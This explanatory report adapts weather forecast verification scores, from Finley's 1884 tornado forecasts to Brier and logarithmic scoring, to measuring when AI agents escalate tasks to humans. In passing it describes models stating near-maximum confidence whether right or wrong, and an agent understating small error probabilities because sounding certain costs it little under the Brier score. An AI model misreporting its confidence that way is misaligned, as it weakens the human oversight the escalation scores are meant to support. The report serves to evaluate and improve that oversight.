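# Scoring an AI agent's escalation judgments with the methods of weather forecast verification

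## What is scored when an AI agent asks for help

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened and expresses the match as a score. Meteorologists have worked on it for about 140 years, mostly for rain, storms and temperature, but its methods suit any prediction that later proves right or wrong. AI agents make such predictions. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. While working, it can escalate, which means stopping to hand a case, or a question about the case, to a human or a stronger AI system. An agent that escalates too rarely lets its mistakes through, and one that escalates everything saves no work. Companies that deploy agents therefore want to know whether the agents escalate at the right moments, and the scores that weather services use offer a way to check.

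### Escalation as a forecast

An agent that handles refund requests for a shop drafts a decision on each request, then either carries it out or passes it to an employee. Passing it on makes sense when the draft probably needs correction, so escalating amounts to forecasting that it does, and carrying it out amounts to the opposite forecast. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) builds on this idea with a model of automation in which an agent makes a prediction, estimates the probability that the prediction is correct, and escalates when the estimate falls below a threshold. Every tool call or committed change is then also a choice not to ask for help, so an agent makes these forecasts continually, mostly without stating them.

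The estimate can also change during a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a junior model that estimates the probability that it will succeed, updates that estimate using signs of uncertainty in its output, and defers to a stronger model once deferring has the higher expected benefit. The paper leaves open whether those signs are accurate enough in current models for the method to be worthwhile.

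Some escalations don't predict an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its predicted chance of success is too low, but also if the action is irreversible or costs more than the agent may spend alone. An agent that asks before it deletes a folder may have good reason to expect that the deletion is right. Counting that question as a false alarm would penalize the agent for following its instructions. The log must therefore record why each escalation happened, so that the scorer can count only those that signal a possible error. This report uses "flag" for any yes/no signal of a possible error; a counted escalation is a flag that also stops the work.

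### What counts as needing correction

Whether a case "needs correction" is less clearly defined than whether rain reached a gauge. It can mean at least two things: that the planned action is wrong, or that a competent reviewer would change it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use something close to the second meaning, since they treat recorded human decisions as the truth. In one of their tasks, the agent predicts whether a lender approved a loan application. If the agent predicts a rejection and the lender had approved the loan, the prediction counts as an error, even if the borrower later defaulted.

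Users mostly care about whether the agent's plan was actually wrong, but that may come to light late or never. A reviewer can judge a plan immediately, even one the agent never carried out, but the verdict depends on who the reviewer is and how much they like to rewrite. For everyday logs, the reviewer's verdict is probably the workable standard.

A benchmark can avoid the difficulty by planting the events. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and had annotators create three to five gaps, called blockers, in each by removing or muddling essential information. One database task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. The team kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers supplied.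 The list of blockers exists before any agent starts work, but the designers, rather than the ordinary flow of work, determine how often help is needed.

Planted blockers also settle how to score lucky guesses. Most coding benchmarks score only the finished result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement does as well as one that asks. The guesser's silence is correct if the event is defined as "the planned action is wrong", but a miss if it is defined as "essential information is missing". Both definitions are defensible, but a scorer who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick whichever gives the score they want.

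Meteorologists face a milder form of this problem. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that specialists maintain, notes that gauges and other observations contain errors, and that verifiers usually ignore them, which is safe while those errors are much smaller than the forecast's own. Two reviewers of an agent's work may well disagree more than two rain gauges do. Weather services also write their rules down, as in the National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2009), a numbered instruction that opens with a list of changes since the 2005 edition. For forecasts of a single number, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that one can tell whether a scoring method rewards the right forecast only after fixing which quantity, such as the mean or the median, the forecaster is to report.

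### The four cells

Once the event is defined, every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the agent flagged it and whether the event occurred. As a running example, suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and flags 80 of them, and 50 of the 1,000 need correction.

| | Needed correction | Did not need correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 hits | 50 false alarms | 80 |
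| Not flagged | 20 misses | 900 correct negatives | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three ratios follow from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of cases needing correction that the agent flagged: 30 / 50 = 0.60. Weather services call it the probability of detection, and machine learning calls it recall.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of flags that were not needed: 50 / 80 = 0.625. One minus this ratio is what machine learning calls precision.
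- The false detection rate is the share of sound cases that the agent flagged anyway: 50 / 950 = 0.053.

The last two have the same numerator and are easy to confuse, but they describe different people's experience. For an employee who receives the flags, five in eight were unnecessary. A customer whose request the agent handled correctly had about a one in nineteen chance of a needless delay. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives, for a hit rate of 0.78, a false alarm ratio of 0.32 and a false detection rate of 0.15. The agent's false alarm ratio is about twice that forecaster's and its false detection rate is about a third, largely because errors are rarer in the agent's work than rain is in the forecaster's year.

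The 50 errors also differ from rainy days, which a forecaster does not cause, because the agent helps to cause its own errors.

No single ratio is safe to quote alone. An agent can raise its hit rate by flagging more and lower its false detection rate by flagging less, with no better judgment in either case. The HiL-Bench results show how much one ratio can hide. On the database tasks, 54% of the questions from Claude Opus 4.6 addressed a real blocker, as did 55% of those from GPT-5.3-Codex, so the two models had nearly the same false alarm ratio. Claude uncovered 61% of the blockers and Codex 14%. (The benchmark counts questions for the one figure and blockers for the other. It has no correct negatives, since nobody can count the questions that an agent rightly left unasked, and so it yields no false detection rate.)

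The running example also shows that changing the definition of a correction can change the agent's scores even when its work stays the same. Suppose reviewers reworded ten of the 50 unnecessarily flagged drafts without changing the decision. If the scorer counts rewording as correction, hits rise to 40, the hit rate rises to 0.67, and the false alarm ratio falls to 0.50. But reviewers with the same taste would also reword some of the 900 unflagged drafts. If they reworded 90 of them, misses would rise from 20 to 110 and the hit rate would fall to 0.27.

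Somebody has to read unflagged work to find those 90 drafts. The false alarm ratio takes little extra effort to calculate, because a human sees the flagged cases anyway. Calculating the other two ratios means reviewing the 920 cases that the agent did not flag, or a random sample of them.

Flagged cases are harder to score because the escalation stops the work, and the suspect action may never run. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it had to answer, then the same questions with an option to abstain. It got 637 right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it answered 434 questions, 300 of them correctly, and abstained on the other 566.

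The four cells can be estimated from these totals. If the 300 were questions the model had also got right before, then 337 of the abstentions were unnecessary and 229 were warranted. That gives a hit rate of 0.63, a false alarm ratio of 0.60 and a false detection rate of 0.53. These figures are approximate because the model's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions. They probably also overstate how cautious the model is by default, because its instructions included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

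### A flag and a probability

In the same experiments, Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence in the forced round predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty did. At about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain, with a gradual change on either side. In the terms used here, that is a threshold for flagging at a 23% probability of needing correction. The team then added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence to 66.5% under the strongest push toward low confidence.

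A flag thus means, roughly, that the agent's estimate of the probability that a task needs correction exceeded its threshold. Two agents with identical estimates and different thresholds will fill the four cells differently, so the table alone cannot show whether an agent judges poorly or is merely cautious. Flags also discard the probabilities, which cannot be recovered from them. Among the 80 flags in the running example, one task might have had a 90% chance of needing correction and another 25%, but a reviewer with time for only ten cases could not tell them apart. With stated probabilities, the reviewer could start with the tasks most likely to need correction, or set a different threshold later.

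Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, called the habit of leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. Murphy's work gives "inconsistency" a particular meaning.

### Three senses of a good forecast

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three senses in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit users get from acting on the forecast.

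Consistency is the hardest to observe. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. They point out that it is the only one of the three that the forecaster fully controls. An agent is consistent if its stated confidence or its flags match its internal signals, and researchers have somewhat better access to those signals than to a forecaster's judgments. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a standard they call faithful uncertainty, under which "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which anyone can test by repeating the question.

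A model's stated confidence often doesn't match its internal judgment. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though simple classifiers trained on the same models' internal states can partly separate right answers from wrong ones. It is less clear which internal signal should count as the agent's judgment. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence both from the probabilities a model assigned to its answers and from a separate self-rating. Each measure helped predict abstention independently of the other, and neither captured all the information about confidence in the model's activations. Anyone testing whether an agent's stated confidence is consistent with its judgment therefore has to specify which signal they are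 using.

An agent that gives the same false answer every time and reports high confidence is consistent but wrong, and Yona and colleagues call the result an honest mistake. That mistake counts against the agent's quality, which the three ratios measure only in part. An agent that gave each of the 1,000 tasks a 5% probability of needing correction would match the overall frequency perfectly but give no help in finding the 50 that needed correction.

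Any flag is limited by how well the model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers. A common measure of this is the chance that confidence is higher on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues put typical published results for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a value of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, in effect a false detection rate of 0.52. At a value of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

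Forecast quality is also separate from success at the task. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model played a game with hidden information and stated its belief about the hidden state separately from its moves. Of the 62 captures it made at high stated confidence, one was correct. A model this overconfident can still win the game, so counting wins would not reveal the overconfidence.

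Value depends on the user. *Forecast verification* gives the example of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast of high quality that helps hardly anyone. It also accepts deliberate overforecasting of fog at airports, despite the false alarms, because a missed fog is expensive. For agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider two costs, the human labor that each escalation takes and the larger loss from each wrong action that goes ahead. Murphy warned that value need not rise steadily with quality if one measures only a single aspect of quality. Suppose the agent in the running example sends 100 more flags and catches five more errors, raising its hit rate from 0.60 to 0.70. A hospital that uses it to check drug doses might gladly pay for the extra reviews, while the shop that uses it for refunds would probably prefer the old agent.

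## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 and the trouble with rare events

The agent in the running example had 30 hits and 900 correct negatives, so it judged 930 of its 1,000 tasks correctly, and the company that runs it could truthfully report 93% accuracy. But an agent that never flags anything would have judged 950 correctly while catching none of the errors. A dispute over tornado forecasts exposed this weakness of accuracy as a measure in 1884, and weather services still use the scores that came out of that dispute.

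### Right 96.6% of the time

Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to forecast tornadoes in March 1884. Twice a day he declared conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, in most cases for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results for March to May:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
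|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Not forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of correct forecasts by month and district. The overall figures ran from 95.6% to 98.6%, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center. Later accounts describe these figures as Finley's claim, although Murphy found no comment on them in the text of the article. Across all 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct.

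Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces the opening of the reply, where Gilbert traces the error to treating a rare event and its absence as equally difficult to forecast. A writer who signed as "G." had already made the point in a letter in *Science* in August. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes the letter's proposal to measure an expert's work by how far it exceeds that of "the man who knows nothing of the subject", and suspects that G. was Gilbert.

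Finley's forecasts did show some skill. If he had placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have come true. In fact 28 did, some 15 times as many, as Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. Percent correct hides this because it counts a false alarm the same as a miss. Compared with always forecasting "no tornado", Finley gained one correct forecast for each tornado forecast that came true and lost one for each that failed, so he finished with 44 fewer correct forecasts. He could even have raised his percentage by tossing a coin for each tornado forecast and withdrawing about half of them. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, puts the result at 97.4%.

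As with tornado forecasts, an agent whose flags are wrong more than half the time gets a lower percent correct than one that never flags. Flagging a task with a 40% chance of needing correction therefore lowers the agent's expected score, even if a wrong refund would cost the shop far more than a minute of an employee's time.

### Four scores that replaced percent correct

Gilbert began by leaving out the correct negatives, most of which are easy. The result is now called the critical success index, or CSI:

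CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Finley's CSI is 28 / 123 = 0.23, and the agent's is 30 / 100 = 0.30. A forecaster who never flags now scores zero. But random flags also produce some hits, so Gilbert proposed a further score that subtracts them:

chance hits = flags × events / all cases

Gilbert skill score = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

Correcting for Finley's 1.8 chance hits lowers his score only to 0.22. The agent's expected number of chance hits is 80 × 50 / 1,000 = 4, so its corrected score is 26 / 96 = 0.27. Both corrections are small because random flags seldom coincide with rare events.

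When events are common, chance can account for a very large share of the hits. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got more than a third of the questions wrong. Its abstentions have a CSI of 229 / 700 = 0.33, slightly better than the running agent's. But random abstention would have produced about 205 of the 229 hits, so the Gilbert score is only 0.05. Abstaining on every question would have given a CSI of 0.36.

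The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce took a different approach in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible witness answers some share of the questions, and that an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying yes at a fixed rate whatever the truth. Let i be the infallible witness's share and j the ignorant witness's rate of saying yes. In the terms used here, the equations that Beh sets out become:

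hit rate = i + (1 − i) × j

false detection rate = (1 − i) × j

Subtracting one from the other leaves i, the share of infallible answers, which Peirce took as the measure of success:

Peirce skill score = hit rate − false detection rate

Finley scores 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52, and the agent scores 0.600 − 0.053 = 0.55. The agent's table is what we would expect if an oracle handled 55% of the tasks and a guesser handled the other 45%, flagging about 12% of them at random.

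The Heidke skill score returns to percent correct and removes the part that chance explains:

Heidke skill score = (correct − correct by chance) / (all cases − correct by chance)

With 100 tornado forecasts placed at random, Finley could have expected to be right about 2,655.6 times. He was right 2,708 times, which is 52.4 more than chance out of a possible 147.4, so his score is 0.36. The agent could have expected 4 hits and 874 correct negatives by chance, so its score is (930 − 878) / (1,000 − 878) = 0.43. Heidke published this score in 1926, but Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had derived it for yes/no forecasts in 1888. Doolittle objected to averaging unlike kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing chance from such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

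Later authors rediscovered most of these scores and renamed them, so the same number can turn up under several labels:

| Score | Other names | Finley | Agent | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.93 | Nothing |
| CSI | Threat score, Jaccard coefficient | 0.23 | 0.30 | The mass of correct negatives |
| Gilbert | Equitable threat score | 0.22 | 0.27 | Correct negatives and lucky hits |
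| Peirce | True skill statistic, Youden's J | 0.52 | 0.55 | Flagging without regard to the event |
| Heidke | Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.43 | Lucky hits and lucky correct negatives |

Stephenson adds to the confusion by calling the CSI the "Gilbert skill score". The F1 score common in machine learning is also a rescaled CSI, equal to 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), or 0.46 for the agent. The same formula turns the Gilbert score into the Heidke score, so the two scores rank any two forecasters in the same order and reporting both adds no information.

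### The same judgment at three base rates

Gilbert was already dissatisfied with the CSI in 1884. In a passage that Beh quotes, he warned that "with the same skill in inference" it would be larger or smaller depending on whether the events were frequent or rare.

Suppose the agent from the running example moves between three workloads that differ only in their base rate, the share of tasks that need correction. In each workload, it flags 60% of the tasks that need correction and 5.3% of those that do not.

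| Per 1,000 tasks | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 | 30 | 120 |
| Misses | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 52 | 50 | 42 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| CSI | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gilbert | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Heidke | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Peirce | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Percent correct | 94.4 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| Percent correct with no flags | 99.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |

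As the base rate rises from 1% to 20%, hits increase twentyfold, while false alarms fall only slightly because most tasks are sound in all three workloads. At a base rate of 1%, an employee who reads the flags finds nine in ten unnecessary and may well stop taking them seriously. At 20%, another employee finds about three in four justified. The two employees would describe very different agents, even though the agent's judgment is the same in both workloads.

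The Gilbert and Heidke scores rise almost as steeply as the CSI, despite their correction for chance. *Forecast verification* recommends the Gilbert score for fairer comparisons between climates, since rain is easier to forecast correctly where it is common. The correction ensures that random flagging scores zero everywhere, but it does not keep a skilled forecaster's score constant, as the table shows.

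This problem is more serious for agents because an agent, unlike Finley, can cause more of the events it is scored on detecting. Ebert and Milne call it "only a poor joke" for a forecaster to plead that more tornadoes would have improved the score. But if an agent's work gets worse and it makes four times as many errors while noticing the same share of them, its CSI rises from 0.30 to 0.50, even though the number of errors it misses rises from 20 to 80.

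### Why the Peirce score does not move

The Peirce score stays at 0.55 because it is the share of tasks needing correction that were flagged, minus the share of sound tasks that were flagged. Adding more tasks of either kind does not change these shares if the new tasks are flagged at the same rate as before. The CSI and the false alarm ratio both combine hits and false alarms in their denominators, so they depend on the proportion of tasks that need correction.

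When events are rare, however, the separate denominators mean that each false alarm lowers the Peirce score very little. Finley's 72 false alarms, spread over 2,752 cases without a tornado, subtract only 0.026 from a hit rate of 0.549. Twice as many would have lowered his Peirce score only from 0.52 to 0.50, but his CSI from 0.23 to 0.14. Turning one miss into a hit adds 1/51 to the Peirce score, and one more false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one extra hit offsets about 54 false alarms. As events become rarer, the score approaches the hit rate.

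Verification specialists disagree about whether this is a fault. Stephenson calls it a weakness, and *Forecast verification* suggests using the score only for more frequent events. Ebert and Milne see it as a reason to prefer the Peirce score for rare and severe events, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both have a Heidke score of 0.619, but the first has a Peirce score of 0.823 and the second has 0.498.

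Ebert and Milne are right that equal weights make little sense for tornadoes or avalanches, but the Peirce score sets its weights by the base rate, regardless of what the errors cost. In the running example, one extra hit offsets 19 false alarms. If the agent's work improved until only 1% of tasks needed correction, one extra hit would offset 99, although a wrong refund and an employee's time would cost the same as before. A forecaster can also exploit the small penalty for false alarms, as the Australian weather warnings discussed below show. Not everyone agrees that misses matter more than false alarms. In 1887 General William B. Hazen ordered an end to tornado forecasting because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

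### Comparing one workload with another

A company comparing its refund agent, which has a base rate of 5%, with an invoice agent at 20% should use their hit rates and false detection rates. The Peirce score can summarize the two rates if both appear beside it. Percent correct, the false alarm ratio, the CSI, and the Gilbert and Heidke scores work for comparing agents on the same tasks, or on workloads with nearly the same base rate.

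Stephenson proposes another summary that does not depend on the base rate, the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (hits × correct negatives) / (misses × false alarms)

The odds ratio is higher for Finley (45) than for the agent (27), but the Peirce score puts the agent slightly ahead. The agent flags more freely, which affects the two scores differently. Stephenson reports that the odds ratio stays almost constant as a forecaster's threshold changes. If that held for Finley, he would have caught about 72% of tornadoes at the agent's false detection rate, while the agent caught 60% of errors. A small gap in Peirce scores may therefore reflect different thresholds rather than better judgment.

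The difference of about 0.02 between the two Peirce scores may also be noise, because it is well below the standard error of either score. Stephenson calculates a standard error of 0.069 for Finley's score, and the same formula gives 0.070 for the agent's. Precision depends mainly on the number of errors rather than the number of tasks. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 tasks contain only ten errors, and the standard error grows to about 0.16. Matching the precision of the original example at that rate would take about 5,000 tasks.

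The comparison also requires counting cases the same way in both workloads. Suppose each of the agent's tasks involves 20 tool calls, and every call is logged as a case. There are then 20,000 cases, with the same 80 flags and 50 errors. Percent correct rises from 93% to 99.65% and the Peirce score from 0.55 to 0.60, only because there are more correct negatives, but the CSI stays at 0.30.

That makes the CSI useful where correct negatives are hard to define or impossible to count, and Ebert and Milne also accept this use. HiL-Bench, the benchmark with planted gaps described earlier, is one example. Its percentages for the database tasks give a CSI of roughly 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-5.3-Codex, ignoring the difference between counting questions and counting blockers. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the base rate does not distort the comparison.

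Smaller cases also produce more near misses. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen (not the general) complained that a tornado five miles outside the forecast district counted twice against the forecaster, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. If every step is a case, an agent that flags the step just before the faulty one is also penalized twice. Hazen gave partial credit according to distance, which raised the success rate of Finley's forecasts for June 1885 from 15% to 49%. The weights were Hazen's working assumption, so anyone giving an agent similar credit should fix the weights before seeing the results.

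The arithmetic above holds the hit rate and false detection rate fixed, but in practice they may change with the workload. Hazen doubted that even a very good knowledge of tornadoes would help much in a district that had one every ten years. An agent may likewise miss a kind of error that it rarely encounters. If its Peirce score falls when it moves to a workload with fewer errors, the base rate alone cannot explain the drop, and someone should read the misses to see what kinds of error the agent overlooks.

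## Probability-of-rain forecasts and the Brier score

The scores from the Finley affair are all for yes-or-no forecasts, but rain forecasters often give a probability. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a way to score probability forecasts, and it works equally well for an agent that estimates the probability that each task needs correction.

### A year of rain forecasts for Tampere

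In 2003 the Finnish Meteorological Institute issued daily forecasts of the chance of rain in Tampere, a city in south central Finland. Rain meant more than 0.2 mm. Ebert (2007), in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, tabulates 346 of the day-ahead forecasts:

| Stated probability | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| 10% | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 59 | 5 | 8% |
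| 30% | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| 40% | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| 50% | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 60% | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 70% | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| 80% | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| 90% | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 100% | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| All | 346 | 81 | 23% |

Unless it is 0% or 100%, no single forecast in the table is simply right or wrong. The Brier score therefore measures how far each probability lay from the outcome and averages over many days:

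Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. After a 30% forecast, a dry day contributes a squared error of 0.09 and a wet day contributes 0.49. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The Tampere forecasts score 0.1445. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses a formula that also includes the squared error of the "no rain" probability, so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice the modern ones.

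Whether 0.1445 is good depends on how hard the year was to forecast. Someone who knew only that it would rain on 23.4% of the days, and who gave that figure every morning, would have scored 0.1793. The Brier skill score expresses the improvement over this reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

The Brier skill score for the Tampere forecasts is 0.19, which means their error was 19% lower than if the forecasters had always given the base rate. Their forecasts for two days ahead scored only 0.05, according to CAWCR.

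### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability, from the first column of the table, on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency, from the last column, on the vertical axis. If it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, that point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that it rained less often than forecast, which meteorologists call overforecasting. Ten of the eleven Tampere points lie below the diagonal. The stated probabilities add up to about 127 expected wet days, but there were 81.

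Most versions of the diagram also have a horizontal line at the base rate. If every point lay on that line, it would rain equally often whatever the forecaster said, and the forecasts would be useless for telling one day from another. A third line runs halfway between the horizontal line and the diagonal. A group of forecasts improves the skill score only if its point is on the diagonal's side of this line, where the observed frequency is closer to the stated probability than to the base rate. The Tampere forecasts from 30% to 60%, which cover 104 days, fail this test. After a forecast of 60% it rained 27% of the time, hardly more than on an average day. Ebert concludes that the forecasts beat the base rate only when they were near 0 or 1.

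The diagram also needs to show how often the forecaster used each probability. Forecasts that are often close to 0% or 100% are called sharp. *Common Verification Methods* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989) shows how sharpness can mislead. It compares two statistical methods for forecasting heavy rain at 72 Canadian stations, over about 50,000 cases with a base rate below 5%. A discriminant analysis gave many high probabilities, some near 100%, but heavy rain followed only about 30% of its forecasts above 60%. A regression on the same data was very reliable and never went above 50%. Someone who saw only the forecasts might well have trusted the discriminant analysis more.

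An agent that rarely makes errors will probably face the same choice. If its base rate of error is 5%, a well-informed agent may seldom have grounds to forecast a 90% chance of error, and a forecast of 40% is already eight times the base rate.

### Why an honest report gives the best expected score

Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. To see whether this one succeeds, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p. With probability q it rains and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The forecaster therefore expects:

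expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying out gives p² − 2pq + q, which we can rearrange:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report p appears only in the first term, which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting q. The second term is the error that remains even if the forecaster reports honestly, because the weather is uncertain.

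In the terms of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a scoring rule is proper if honest reporting achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else achieves it. The Brier score is strictly proper. Percent correct, with any probability above 50% counted as a yes, is proper but not strictly so, since a forecaster who believes 5% loses nothing by reporting 40%. (Gneiting and Raftery write their rules so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature does the reverse, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing two papers.)

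A small change to the formula destroys the property. Suppose the score is the plain distance between probability and outcome, without the square:

expected absolute error = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

The expected absolute error is a straight line in p, the reported probability. If q, the probability the forecaster believes, is below 50%, the error rises with p, so the best report is 0%. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5% expects an error of 0.095 from reporting 5% and 0.050 from reporting 0%. If q is above 50%, the best report is 100%. Scoring by absolute error therefore pushes the forecaster back to yes-or-no forecasts.

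The effect on real forecasts is large. The Tampere forecasts have a mean absolute error of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.23 from forecasting 0% every day of the year. Under the Brier score, the Tampere forecasts do better, scoring 0.14 against 0.23 for the constant 0%.

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants a good average score. Someone who only wants to finish first in a contest may do better by exaggerating and hoping for luck. The proof also treats q as given, which is a safe assumption for rain. The assumption can fail when a developer trains an agent on the score, because the agent helps to cause its own errors.

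Propriety also doesn't determine how much a dishonest report worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 5%, reporting 0% raises the expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0500, which is a weak incentive for honesty in an agent that finds it convenient to sound certain.

### The logarithmic score and confident misses

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

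logarithmic score = −log₂(probability stated for the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. If the probability of rain is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. Scores are measured in bits, and lower is again better. A forecaster who says 50% scores 1 bit whether or not it rains.

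The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The table shows what each gives to an error that the agent considered unlikely:

| Stated probability of the error that occurred | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Lowering a forecast from 1% to an even smaller probability adds almost nothing to a forecaster's penalty under the Brier score. If a command has a 1% chance of deleting data that someone needs and the agent about to run it states 0.1%, the understatement raises the agent's expected Brier score by less than 1% but its expected logarithmic score by about 25%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better check on whether an agent's small probabilities are accurate for rare and serious errors.

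The logarithmic score can also be too harsh. In Tampere it rained once after a 0% forecast and stayed dry twice after a 100% forecast, and any one of those three days makes the year's logarithmic score infinite. Together they account for only about 6% of the year's total Brier score. The forecasts came in steps of ten percentage points, so "0%" may have meant only "less than 5%". A scorer can avoid the infinite score by treating every 0% as, for example, 0.1%. The choice of floor affects the result, so it belongs in the written rules.

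### Murphy's three terms

A single Brier score does not show whether a forecaster states the wrong numbers or cannot tell one day from another. In 1973 Murphy split the score into parts that separate the two problems. Group the cases by stated probability, as in the Tampere table, and compare each group's observed frequency with the stated probability and with the base rate:

reliability = average of (stated probability − observed frequency in the group)²

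resolution = average of (observed frequency in the group − base rate)²

uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate)

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The averages are over all cases, so larger groups count for more. In the reliability diagram, the reliability term measures how far the points are from the diagonal, and the resolution term measures how far they are from the horizontal line.

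The reliability term has a misleading name because it measures a lack of reliability. A small value is good, and a perfectly reliable forecaster has a value of zero. Higher resolution is better because the resolution term is subtracted. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs, so it doesn't measure the forecaster's skill.

Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, finds a shorter route that also explains what the terms mean. Take the forecasts as issued, and make two other sets from the same data. In the relabelled set, replace each stated probability with the frequency actually observed in its group, so that every 60% in Tampere becomes 27%. In the constant set, give the base rate every time. Then:

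- reliability is the Brier score of the issued forecasts minus that of the relabelled ones;
- resolution is the Brier score of the constant forecasts minus that of the relabelled ones;
- uncertainty is the Brier score of the constant forecasts.

Reliability is how much a forecaster could improve the score by changing only the labels. Brier saw this possibility in 1950, when a table of 85 forecasts led him to suggest that the forecaster adjust the scale.

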